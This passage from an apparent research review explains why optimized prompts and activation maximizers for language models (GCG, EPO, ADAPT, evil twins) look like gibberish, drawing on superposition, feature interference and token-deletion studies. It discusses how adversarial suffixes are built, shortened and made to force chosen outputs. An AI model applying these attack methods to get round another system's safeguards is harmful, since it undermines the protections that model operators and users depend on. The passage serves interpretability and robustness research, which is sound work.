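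A good starting point mattered more for evil twins. When Melamed and colleagues started GCG from GPT-4's guess at the original request, it found a better substitute than it did from an arbitrary start for 90% of the requests. But GPT-4's guess was also close in meaning to the original request, so the advantage may not come from its readability.

The results were still usually unintelligible. For the request about star formation, GPT-4's guess was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which scored 16.3. Almost every word has to change to turn this into "Describe the star formation process", and a half-changed sentence such as "Describe leads to the creation of new stars?" may score no better than the guess. At each step, GCG takes whichever swap improves the score most, whether or not it leads toward the original, and after a few swaps the sentence is no longer readable. With Zou and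 colleagues' settings of 500 steps and 20 tokens, the search can change each position 25 times on average, so little of a readable start may remain.

The search can reach very different dead ends. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the "for example" neuron, each time from different random tokens, and the highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5 nats, a run's highest activation ranged from 0 to 8.6. The best of these fairly fluent prompts therefore activated the neuron more than three times as strongly as any prompt from the least successful run. One prompt, "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", reached 7.34 with a cross-entropy of 3.48 nats, slightly below the average for real text.

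A researcher who ran the search only once could easily get an unreadable string with a low activation and conclude that the neuron responds most strongly to gibberish. Running the search several times helps guard against this. EPO's restarts also help, because ten rounds after a restart the prompts were typically better than before at every level of fluency. Much of the improvement late in a run was among the more fluent prompts, so stopping early may reduce readability more than activation. This applies only to a search that rewards fluency, since otherwise the search would have no basis for favoring those prompts.

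### Every position needs a token

Melamed and colleagues note in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* that standard GCG starts with a fixed number of tokens. It can replace tokens but not remove them. If a neuron responds mainly to "for example", a twelve-token prompt has about ten other positions to fill. A search without a fluency reward can leave almost anything in those positions, including tokens that helped at an earlier step but no longer do.

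The most strongly activating prompt that Thompson and colleagues list for this neuron is "following column: Thedate*KKril% ). example,", with an activation of 10.16. Most of what comes before the word "example" looks like filler, but it may not be. Extra tokens clearly help when a prompt has to produce a reply. When Cherepanova and Zou lengthened their prompts for LLaMA-2-7B from 20 to 30 tokens, the share that produced the exact text rose from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for headlines. Melamed and colleagues found that replacing almost any token in an evil twin changes its effect, so leftover tokens are probably a small part of the explanation for that kind of string.

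A fixed length also makes some readable prompts harder to reach. To turn "a garden clock" into "a clock in the garden", a person would insert two words and move another. GCG has to overwrite words in place, including those after the phrase, and each intermediate version has to score better than the other candidates in its batch.

These algorithms don't require a fixed length, as Thompson and colleagues point out for EPO. Cardoso and colleagues used a version of EPO that could insert and delete tokens, with prompts of 8 to 15 tokens. GCG, with a fixed length of 10 tokens, still reached a higher activation on 63.2% of the 486 latents. This is weak evidence about the effect of length, however, because GCG also optimized six prompts independently and had no fluency penalty to limit activation.

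### What a better optimizer would change

A search that could change several tokens at once, vary the prompt's length and escape local optima would find more of the readable prompts that score well. EPO-Inpainting, by Graham and colleagues, is a partial version of such a search. Every 15 rounds, it keeps the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the activation and a random selection of the others, and a second language model rewrites the rest. Among prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats, it beat plain EPO on 60% of latents. The 95% confidence interval is 50.5% to 69.6%, so the advantage may be very small.

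How much a better optimizer can achieve also depends on the feedback it gets. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) presents a method that recovers the exact text of a prompt from a model's internal states. The method has access to the state at every position, which depends only on the tokens up to that point. It can therefore try tokens in the first position until one produces the right state, then do the same for the second, and so on. With twelve tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 600,000 trials, even though there are more than 10^56 possible strings. A gradient-based method tested for comparison recovered none of the prompts. A neuron's activation is a single number for the whole prompt, so a search for a prompt that maximizes it can't confirm one token before moving on to the next.

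A program can find the best single token by trying the whole vocabulary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten reward models, which are networks trained to score replies the way people would. They scored every token as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model scored "LOVE" highest, followed by "felicity". The best answer was readable, but human preferences had shaped the target, and a single token can't be out of order. For longer replies, they used GCG because there were too many combinations to test.

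A perfect search would return the highest-scoring prompt, which isn't always readable text. For evil twins, it would return the original request or something that works exactly as well. For the "for example" neuron, the best prompt below 5 nats reached an activation of 8.6, while the best prompt overall reached 10.2, so a better optimizer without a fluency reward would probably still return something odd.

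Cardoso and colleagues' own method, ADAPT, builds its starting prompts from the model's predictions, mixes GCG's swaps with swaps that have high probability under the model, and adds a fluency penalty late in the search. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of latents, and raters found its prompts significantly more interpretable. In a small additional experiment, ADAPT searched for a prompt that would activate two latents together, one for the Marvel films and one for magnets, and produced "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the". The prompt refers to both subjects (Tony Stark is a Marvel character), but it is not a sentence.

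Better optimization can therefore make a prompt more informative without making it readable. It avoids the gibberish that comes from getting stuck at a local optimum, but it can still produce gibberish that scores higher than readable text. Whether such strings score higher depends on how the model combines the effects of unrelated tokens, including any interference between features whose directions overlap.

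## How unrelated tokens can add up to a strong activation

A search may return gibberish because gibberish produces the strongest activations. Interference is one possible cause. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, a measurement of one feature also picks up a little of the others. In a string of unrelated tokens, these small contributions might add up to a high reading for a feature that the text doesn't contain.

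### Features that share directions

Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, written as a list of numbers v and scaled to length 1. When several features are active, their directions add up. If feature i has direction v_i and strength a_i, the layer's activations h are

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

A later part of the network can measure feature j by taking the dot product of h with v_j. The dot product of v_j with itself is 1, so the result is

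readout of j = v_j · h = a_j + the sum of a_i (v_j · v_i) over every other feature i

The term a_j is feature j's own activation, and the sum is the interference from the other features. Each of them contributes its strength multiplied by its overlap with j, which is the dot product of the two features' directions. If the overlap is 0, the directions are at right angles and the features don't interfere with each other.

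A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, and models seem to need many more. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096-dimensional activations but has to choose the next token from more than 128,000. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It can work because the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

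In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks in which the overlaps are easy to see. One had to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent from 90% of the training examples, the network arranged the five directions as a regular pentagon. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their overlap is cos 72°, or 0.31. If a feature is absent but both its neighbors are fully active, its readout is 0.62.

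Networks can tolerate this because most features are inactive on any given input, so there is usually little interference to add up. A neuron can also filter out small readouts by subtracting a constant and returning zero if the result is negative.

### Two active features and twenty

Suppose a neuron reads feature j, subtracts 0.5 and returns zero if the result is negative. Suppose also that several other features are active at strength 1, and that each overlaps with j by 0.1.

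| Active features | Own activation of j | Interference | Readout | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j alone | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| two others | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| j and two others | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| twenty others | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Two unrelated features alone have no effect on the neuron, but twenty together activate it three times as strongly as the feature it normally detects.

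The example assumes that all twenty overlaps are positive. If each were +0.1 or −0.1 at random, most of the interference would cancel. The total would typically be about 0.45 in size (0.1 × √20), and it would exceed the cutoff of 0.5 about 13% of the time. All twenty would be positive only about once in a million draws. A search like GCG doesn't depend on such a draw, because it keeps swaps that raise the target. It therefore tends to replace tokens whose features have negative overlaps with tokens whose features have positive ones.

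A twelve-token prompt can activate twenty features because a single token usually activates several and the model's attention mechanism carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

The example leaves out that language models rescale their activations before each layer uses them, so every additional feature dilutes the others. If k active features have directions at right angles to each other, their sum has length √k. Rescaling it to length 1 reduces the interference from 0.1 × k to 0.1 × √k. Twenty features then give a readout of 0.45, and more than 25 are needed to pass the cutoff. With rescaling, no mixture of other features can produce a higher readout than j would on its own. But j never occurs on its own in real text, so a well-chosen mixture could still produce a higher readout than any natural sentence. Stevinson and colleagues leave the effect of such rescaling to future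 work.

### Why training doesn't remove the problem

Training reduces a language model's average prediction error over a huge amount of text, so a combination of features affects training only in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose each of the twenty features is active at 1% of positions, independently of the others. At least two of them are then active together at about 1.7% of positions, which is often enough for training to push the neuron's cutoff above 0.2. All twenty are active together with probability 10^−40, so the combination will never occur in any training set, and training can't correct the errors the model would make on it.

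Elhage and colleagues point out that even with unlimited data, a network does best by storing extra features and accepting some interference, as long as the features are rare enough.

Strings with high interference may look like gibberish because real features are not independent. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store twenty features in ten dimensions. The features were in two groups of ten, and those in the same group tended to occur together. Within each group, the directions ended up almost at right angles, so the unavoidable overlaps were mainly between the groups. This arrangement limits interference because the overlapping features are rarely active together. If language models do the same, a string can collect a lot of interference only by mixing things that seldom appear in the same text.

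However, directions can also overlap because their features are similar. In image classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained, similar classes such as cats and dogs tended to have closer directions than dissimilar ones. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) write in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that an image optimized for the class "hartebeest" will probably also activate "impala", because the two antelopes look alike. Interference of this kind would make an activation maximizer drift toward related subjects, and a person might still guess the feature from the result. Whether interference leads to gibberish therefore depends on which features overlap.

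### Experiments on small networks

Most experiments on interference concern adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. An adversarial suffix is related, but it adds many new tokens to a request, whereas an adversarial image usually looks the same as the original.

Elhage and colleagues studied the connection in networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. Without superposition, the weights that connect the input features to the first reconstructed feature are

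(1, 0, 0, 0, …)

With superposition, they look more like

(1, ε, −ε, ε, …)

where ε is a small number. The small entries are overlaps. An attacker can raise the first output without touching the first input by slightly increasing the inputs with positive entries and reducing those with negative ones.

Elhage and colleagues limited the attacks to 10% of the average input's length. Gradient-based attacks were difficult because the outputs were cut off at zero 99% of the time, which left no slope to follow, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension. The researchers still hesitate to blame superposition for adversarial examples in practice, because other theories also explain them.

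That experiment controlled superposition by making features rarer. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using networks that store 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data that varied in how rare the features were, then attacked them with a gradient-based method. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

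Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse direction with adversarial training, using an objective split equally between normal and attacked inputs. For data of the same rarity, the resulting networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In the pair of networks they examined closely, average interference was twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. Attacked inputs activated many interfering features in the ordinary network but only a few in the other. They suggest that ordinary training reduces average interference, while adversarial training also reduces the worst case.

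Together, the two interventions are good evidence of a causal link, but only in networks that do nothing except copy their input through a narrow layer.

Stevinson and colleagues went further and predicted the attacks themselves. Their networks received several pieces of evidence for each class and had to choose the class with the most evidence. All the information passed through a layer with a third as many dimensions as there were classes. In a linear network of this kind, one can calculate the most efficient way to change the answer from class j to class k:

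change to each input ∝ (direction of that input) · (direction of k − direction of j)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". An input for a third class should stay the same if its direction favors neither j nor k, and change a lot if it overlaps strongly with one of them.

The researchers used cosine similarity to compare this prediction with the results of a standard gradient-based attack, which doesn't use the formula.

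| Classes | Dimensions | Similarity of attack to prediction | Similarity of random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

The close match mainly confirms that the attack algorithm works well, because the formula gives the best attack on a linear network. The results without compression are more informative. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, they learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. (An attack counted as a success only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.) Attacks in this experiment therefore depended on overlaps between directions.

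The same experiments suggest why an attack on one model may work on another. Attacks made for one network were tested on a second, trained on the same kind of data but with a different random seed. When the inputs were independent, the two networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When each class tended to occur with one partner, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbors often occurred together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

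### Larger networks give mixed results

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, on small photographs. They placed a narrow layer just before the final decision and varied its width. One attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score. The overlaps between the class directions predicted such side effects well when the layer was narrow. With ten classes in two dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but with ten dimensions it was only 0.16.

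Widening the layer reduced the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12 and raised accuracy on normal images from about 58% to 89%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Interference in that layer therefore affected the form of the attacks much more than their success. The attacks may still work because of interference in earlier layers, or for some other reason. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

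Nobody has a good way to adjust superposition directly in large networks, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects it. They compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, with different amounts of adversarial training. SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately with the same number of active latents. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, because an SAE's task should be easier when there are fewer features to separate. But the measure is indirect, since activations that vary in fewer ways would also be easier to reconstruct, even if the features overlapped just as much.

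They also counted the active latents for normal and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average count from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by adding up many small contributions. A weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128, so altering the pixels doesn't seem to be enough to cause a large increase.

There is also evidence against a simple link between superposition and vulnerability. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured the "effective number" of features in a layer:

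F = e^H, where H = −the sum of p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the share of the SAE's total activation that belongs to latent i. If 100 latents have equal shares, F is 100, and if one latent has nearly all of the activation, F is close to 1. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce the effective number of features, as it should if superposition caused vulnerability. Adversarial training made networks more robust but increased the number on simple tasks with plenty of capacity, while the number fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks. The ResNet18 result fits this pattern, since those networks had learned the difficult task of sorting ImageNet photographs into many classes.

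The findings are easier to reconcile if the arrangement of features matters more than their number. Even in the small networks that Gorton and Lewis trained, robust models often resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would suggest. A network could store many features and still keep apart the ones that would do the most harm in combination. Measuring how much superposition a language model has therefore wouldn't be enough to predict whether its activation maximizers are gibberish.

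### Noise in optimized images

Optimizing an image to activate a neuron also gives unreadable results, and these can't come from the difficulty of searching over tokens. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) suggest that the noise from unconstrained gradient ascent is closely related to adversarial examples. If the optimization runs long enough, some of what the neuron really detects usually appears too, but the noise dominates.

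In a typical example from Nguyen and colleagues, an image optimized for the class "bell pepper" strongly activates the class but looks like nothing recognizable. If the same optimization starts from a real photograph instead, it can easily produce an adversarial example, which still looks like the original to a person.

Interference is one possible cause of the noise in optimized images. Olah and colleagues attribute part of the noise to another, a pair of operations that many image networks use to shrink an image as it passes through the layers. These operations create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which can then appear in the optimized image. Models such as Pythia and Gemma don't have these operations, so this explanation doesn't apply to text.

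Another experiment more clearly separates the effect of the network from the effect of the search. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, another image classifier. Starting from photographs or random noise, they used gradient ascent to find images that activated chosen components of the layer just before the final classification. They added nothing to make the images look natural.

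For the ordinary network, the optimized images were usually meaningless or hardly different from the starting image. For the robust one, they contained recognizable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs. Optimizing for the same component produced the same kind of pattern from different starting images. The pattern also appeared in the real test images that activated the component most, so it wasn't just a product of the optimization.

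Since the two networks had the same architecture and were searched with the same method, the difference must come from what they had learned. This is the best evidence that unreadable activation maximizers can result from what a model has learned. It also suggests that a better search wouldn't have been enough, because gradient ascent easily found images that produced high activations in the ordinary network, but those images meant nothing to a person.

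Engstrom and colleagues also found an image counterpart to evil twins. In the ordinary network, they could easily make one photograph's internal representation nearly match that of a completely different photograph while hardly changing how it looked. In the robust network, images had to look similar to have similar representations.

The images that Engstrom and colleagues obtained don't show that interference was what changed, because they are also compatible with another well-known theory. It holds that networks learn to use faint patterns that people can't see but that do help predict the right answer. Adversarial training would then stop a network from using them. If this theory is right, a noisy image may be an accurate picture of what the ordinary network detects. If interference is the cause, the noise is instead made up of features that have little to do with the target.

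Nobody appears to have published the same test on a language model. The closest work on text is *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (2022), which trained text classifiers to resist attacks that slightly change the input and checked whether they relied on the same words before and after an attack. In one illustration, a classifier labels both versions of a film review correctly, but relies on "clever" in the original and on "cinema" in the altered one. The study did not search for inputs that activate a feature, so it doesn't show whether robust language models have more readable activation maximizers.

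For such a test, researchers could train two copies of a language model, one of them adversarially, and run GCG on matching features in both without a fluency reward. The adversarial training would be the difficult part, because if it only taught the model to refuse requests that contain strange strings, it might leave the underlying features unchanged.

### Interference in language models

There is some direct evidence that features interfere in language models. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to find pairs of features with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They judged each feature's meaning from a short description written by another model. They then added the direction of one feature in a pair to the model's activations and measured whether the next-token predictions moved toward words associated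 with the other feature.

The predictions moved in that direction, and they moved more for pairs with larger overlaps. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-70M. In a second version of the experiment, Gong and colleagues used gradients calculated from the unrelated feature's top tokens instead of its direction. The effects were about ten times as large but hardly depended on the overlap between the two features, so something other than simple overlap probably contributed.

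These results support the first step of the argument, that an unrelated feature can influence a target, but they don't show that optimized strings work this way. Gong and colleagues added vectors directly to the activations and adjusted their strength for each case, whereas a prompt can only produce the activations that its tokens allow.

### Searching along random directions

Thompson and colleagues did use prompts in their experiment with random directions. The directions were in Pythia-12B's residual stream, the list of 5,120 numbers that each layer takes as input and adds to. They tested 50 directions at each of seven layers, from 4 to 28. For each direction, they measured how closely the model's rescaled activations aligned with it on EPO's prompts, 1,024 random prompts and passages from a scan of the Pile.

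Some directions are much easier to align with than others, so they converted the results to a common scale:

z = (alignment − mean for random prompts) / standard deviation for random prompts

If the scores of random prompts follow a bell curve, the best of 1,024 should have a z-score of a little over 3. EPO reached about 7.5 when cross-entropy was not limited. Its alignments were high at all seven layers, though noticeably lower in the middle ones.

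A random direction is a useful test case because it almost certainly doesn't match any feature the model learned. Its overlap with any other direction is typically only about 1/√5,120, or 0.014, so a high alignment must come from many small contributions, or from a few active features that happen to overlap more than usual. EPO's success shows that a search over tokens can find combinations whose effects add up in an arbitrary direction.

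EPO's advantage over the Pile disappeared when its prompts had to stay below a cross-entropy of 6 nats per token, so the strongest alignments came from unusual text. But EPO could still find fluent prompts, with about the same range of cross-entropy as the Pile, within three standard deviations of the best alignment.

This doesn't prove that interference favors gibberish, for several reasons. One is that gibberish strings are far more numerous. At most about 2 × 10^31 of the 2.4 × 10^56 possible strings have a cross-entropy below 6 nats, and the best member of a larger group will usually score higher even if the group is no better on average. As a rough illustration, suppose that the scores of all strings were independent and followed the same bell curve. The best string below 6 nats would then have a z-score of about 12 and the best overall would have one of about 16, so gibberish would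 score highest just because there is more of it.

The searches also differed in size, since the scan covered 100 million tokens while a run of EPO measures 76,800 prompts, only some of which are fluent. The similar results below 6 nats don't show that either method came close to the best fluent prompt. If the estimate of 12 is roughly right, both fell well short of it.

Finally, a random direction has no activation of its own, so the experiment can't show how much interference contributes when the target is a real feature. An activation maximizer for a feature can increase a_j directly by including whatever the feature responds to. The search should select unrelated tokens only if they add more than another relevant token would.

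### Where real features fit in

For Pythia-12B's "for example" neuron, relevant tokens seem to matter more than unrelated ones for strong activation. Thompson and colleagues found many unrelated prompts that activated it up to about 5, but almost every prompt above that contained a phrase related to examples. Even the largely unreadable string with the highest activation contained the word "example". Unrelated tokens could therefore account for this neuron's moderate activations, and perhaps for part of its highest ones.

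For a neuron in layer 3, by contrast, even the strongest prompts mixed words such as "nodal" and "modules", numbered list items such as "1:", and the word "depending". The researchers couldn't easily work out what the neuron does. Interference might explain the mixture, but the model might instead use the neuron for several purposes. In that case, the best prompt would combine several of the neuron's triggers and look like gibberish even if no features overlapped by accident.

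SAE latents should have less of this problem, because SAEs are designed to separate such mixtures. The ratings that Cardoso and colleagues collected for latents are evidence against interference as the main explanation. Raters found GCG's strongest prompts easier to interpret than weaker ones. If GCG reached high activations mostly by adding up unrelated features, the strongest prompts should have been the hardest to interpret.

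A more direct test would be to calculate each term of the readout equation for an optimized string. If a_j is large, the string contains the feature. If a_j is small but the total is still high, the activation comes from interference. Removing tokens one at a time is a cruder test, because an effect that depends on many tokens could come from many small overlaps or from one long phrase.

SAEs could supply estimates of the individual terms, but they learn from ordinary inputs and might not capture what is unusual about an optimized one. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in a large image model by replacing the activations of one layer at a time with an SAE's reconstruction. The model still misclassified between 89% and 99% of the attacked images, depending on the layer, so the reconstruction preserved most of the attack's effect. For text, the SAE's own latents can also respond to interference,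 so a latent that is active on gibberish doesn't prove that its feature is present. Researchers would also need to check whether the tokens that activate it are related to its usual meaning.

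## What the strings contain and how models process them

If an optimized string works through interference, many of its tokens should each contribute a little to the effect. If it works because it contains a few tokens that the model really responds to, those should account for most of the effect, and the rest should be leftovers from the search. Several groups have tested this by deleting or replacing tokens in optimized strings and measuring what changes. Most studied prompts optimized for a reply, but there is some similar evidence for activation maximizers.

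### Keywords, fillers and the last token

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analyzed prompts for six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They had each model continue passages from Wikipedia, then used a variant of GCG to find ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations. They found 208 such prompts for their main model, Pythia-6.9B.

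The researchers first deleted as many tokens as they could without changing the continuation. They were able to shorten 73.2% of the prompts, removing an average of 2.6 of the ten tokens from each. About a fifth of all tokens were therefore unnecessary, as one would expect from a search that has to fill a fixed number of positions. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and unusual characters made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of the remaining ones.

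One of the shortened prompts is "throne wereiveredceryassociated pursuing Somerset where", after which the model writes "he was arrested and imprisoned in the Tower of London." The last token, "where", leads naturally into the reply. Last tokens typically do this, and they could almost never be removed. Most pairs of neighboring tokens inside the optimized prompts never occur in the Pile, but the pairs made up of a prompt's last token and the reply's first token are about as common as pairs in ordinary text.

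Rakotonirina and colleagues then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the Pile. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the reply unchanged. The average was 303 substitutes, but the median was only 15, so some tokens carry much more specific information than others. Many unrelated tokens can replace a filler, although deleting it changes the reply. In the example above, "print" can replace "ivered". Keywords have few substitutes, and these tend to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

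Replacing a keyword sometimes changes the reply in a sensible way. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one prompt, "the largest city in Arizona" became "the largest city in Canada". But only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the reply, and the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in just 59% of those cases.

The keywords are some evidence against interference as the main explanation, because their few substitutes resemble them in meaning. We wouldn't particularly expect that if the keywords mattered only because of accidental overlaps between features. But tokens with similar meanings also tend to have similar embeddings, so they might share some of those overlaps.

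The order of the tokens matters, so the prompts are more than lists of keywords. Shuffling every token except the last produced replies that had almost nothing in common with the originals, with an average similarity of 0.06 on a scale where 1 means identical text. Shuffling also breaks up words made of several tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

Ordinary text had much of the same structure. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation, often leaving a telegraphic fragment or a seemingly unstructured list. The last token was again the most important. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025), an evolutionary search deleted tokens from clear worked examples until the examples looked like gibberish, and the shortened prompts sometimes improved a model's performance.

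### Why deletion studies seem to disagree

Other studies found that far fewer tokens could be removed. Cherepanova and Zou randomly deleted tokens from 20-token prompts that had made chat models write a chosen sentence. Deleting a single token stopped more than 70% of the prompts from working, and removing all the punctuation stopped 97% of them.

*Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) studied actual adversarial suffixes. It gave each position an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, and a penalty lowered the weights of tokens that contributed little. The program deleted low-weight tokens during the search and restored them if the result got worse. In most cases, more than 83% of the tokens had a high impact. Suffixes from plain GCG that started at 30 tokens became only 7.5% shorter on average, although one shrank to 18 tokens.

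Melamed and colleagues measured the size of each token's effect with the same score that they used to find evil twins:

influence of a token = score of the prompt without the token, compared with the full prompt

One token usually had far more influence than any other. In the evil twin for the book recommendation request, the final "?)." had an influence of 3.68, compared with 2.65 for "URL" and 0.77 for ":**". The pattern held across 17 open models and a small model trained for the study.

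| Study | Deletion | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherepanova and Zou | one random token | exact target sentence | over 70% of prompts fail |
| Rakotonirina and colleagues | as many tokens as possible | exact continuation | 73.2% of prompts can lose a token |
| Mu and colleagues | low-weight tokens, during the search | no increase in the search's loss | 7.5% of tokens deleted |
| Melamed and colleagues | each token in turn | size of the change in the model's replies | one token dominates |

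The first two results are compatible. If only two of a prompt's ten tokens can be deleted without breaking it, deleting a token at random breaks the prompt 80% of the time, but a researcher who tries every token will find one that can be deleted.

The kind of model also matters. Rakotonirina and colleagues could remove a token from 60% of their prompts for OLMo-7B, but from only 27% of those for the version trained to follow instructions. Cherepanova and Zou used chat models, and so did Mu and colleagues. Mu and colleagues' test was also stricter in one respect, because deleting a token can worsen the search's loss without changing the text the model writes. They also deleted tokens during the search, so the search could keep improving the remaining ones.

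Melamed and colleagues' finding that some tokens dominate a prompt's effect is also compatible with Cherepanova and Zou's finding that the prompts are fragile. If a model prefers one word over another by 51% to 49%, changing a token with almost no influence can tip the choice, so that the reply no longer matches the target exactly.

A dominant token is weaker evidence than it seems that a string works through a few triggers, because natural prompts show the same concentration. In the original request for a web address, the final period has an influence of 4.00, and "Construct" comes next with 2.04. A model begins its reply from the last token's position, so that token matters a lot in almost any prompt. The influence of "URL" is more informative, because the word is related to the request and isn't at the end.

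Cherepanova and Zou found further signs that some tokens are meaningful. On average, about two of a prompt's 20 tokens also appeared in the target text, although prompts with more shared tokens weren't significantly more successful. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the sentences, so these tokens apparently indicated the source.

Unnecessary tokens don't explain most of the unreadability. Mu and colleagues' shortened suffixes had a median perplexity of 3,486 under GPT-2, compared with 4,584 for ordinary GCG suffixes, so they were still far from fluent. The necessary tokens evidently form strange combinations too.

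### Rare tokens

Melamed and colleagues trained a small model on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. Its vocabulary was 46,137 whole words and symbols, so its optimized prompts couldn't contain word fragments, but they were still gibberish. For "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed", the search found a prompt that begins "Timothy telling None display colours page" and ends "symbol mitten show puzzle!" A few words, such as "display" and "show", loosely fit the original sentence. Splitting words into tokens may make a search harder, but optimized prompts can be unreadable without it.

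Optimized prompts also use rarer tokens than natural ones. To compare how evenly the prompts used their tokens, Melamed and colleagues calculated the normalized entropy:

normalized entropy = −(the sum of p_i ln p_i) / ln n

Here p_i is token i's share of all the tokens used, and n is the number of different tokens. The value is 1 if every token is equally common, and lower if a few tokens dominate, as "the" and "and" do in English. For the TinyStories model, it was 0.90 for optimized prompts and 0.71 for natural ones. For Pythia-1.4B, the values were 0.93 and 0.80.

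Melamed and colleagues suggest that models may have learned too little about some rare tokens during training, which gives those tokens a stronger effect during the search. A simpler possibility is that GCG chooses from the entire vocabulary, where most tokens are rare, and doesn't favor common words just because they are common. A search that drew tokens almost evenly from the vocabulary would produce high entropy even if rare tokens had no special effect.

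The tokens in optimized prompts aren't completely random. Cherepanova and Zou estimated how uncertain a token is given the token before it. For LLaMA-2-7B, the value was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for optimized prompts and 12.06 for natural prompts. By this measure, optimized prompts are about a fifth of the way from random strings to natural text.

### The "example" neuron

For activation maximizers, the most detailed evidence comes from Thompson and colleagues, who examined the results of their 60 EPO runs on the "for example" neuron, number 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. The prompts that activated it strongly included ordinary phrases, misspellings and combinations of several triggers:

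| End of the prompt | Type of trigger | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| frequency, so for example | ordinary phrase | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| alterations (* ejemplo | Spanish word | 9.66 | 7.64 |
| Source (For exampl, | misspelling | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| price (ie example, if | combination | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| topic, for EX'd example | combination | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| number (so for example | ordinary phrase | 7.68 | 10.13 |

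The neuron also responds to "eg", "so if" and "exmaple". The misspellings make the strings look stranger, but they are real triggers, and finding "exmaple" in real text would require scanning a large dataset. Thompson and colleagues interpret the combinations as a sign that the neuron detects several phrases.

The first and last prompts in the table both end in "so for example", so the wording before that phrase must account for the 2.8 difference in their activations. The weaker prompt is fluent ("Use this to program to a specific frequency"), while the stronger one begins "Longlowball in percent apart used number". The extra activation could come from interference or from words that often appear near examples. In half of the 14 prompts that Thompson and colleagues list for this neuron, an opening parenthesis comes just before the trigger, as it often does in real writing. Three of the prompts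 contain "percent" or "percentage". These are selected examples, so the counts are only suggestive, but what looks like filler may still be relevant.

A search can also beat real examples by finding effective combinations of tokens that are only slightly unusual. At a cross-entropy of 4 nats, close to the average for real text, EPO's prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than anything comparable in 500 million tokens of the Pile.

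Unrelated prompts can also activate the neuron, up to about 5, so the strongest prompts are a good guide to its strong activations but not to everything it does. A researcher who saw only the strongest prompts might conclude that the neuron has a single meaning.

By contrast, even the strongest prompts for neuron 1000 in layer 3 have no obvious meaning, although they activate it more strongly than the best dataset example, which reaches 4.6. To find out which tokens mattered, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 gradient-suggested replacements for each token. The activation depended mostly on the last few tokens, a pattern they describe as common for neurons in early layers. The activation is therefore less likely to be a sum of small contributions from across the whole string, but a few tokens can still activate many overlapping features.

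These two neurons suggest that the same search can give a clear or a confusing result depending on the target. The layer 3 neuron may respond to something people haven't recognized yet.

### Recovering meaning from scrambled text

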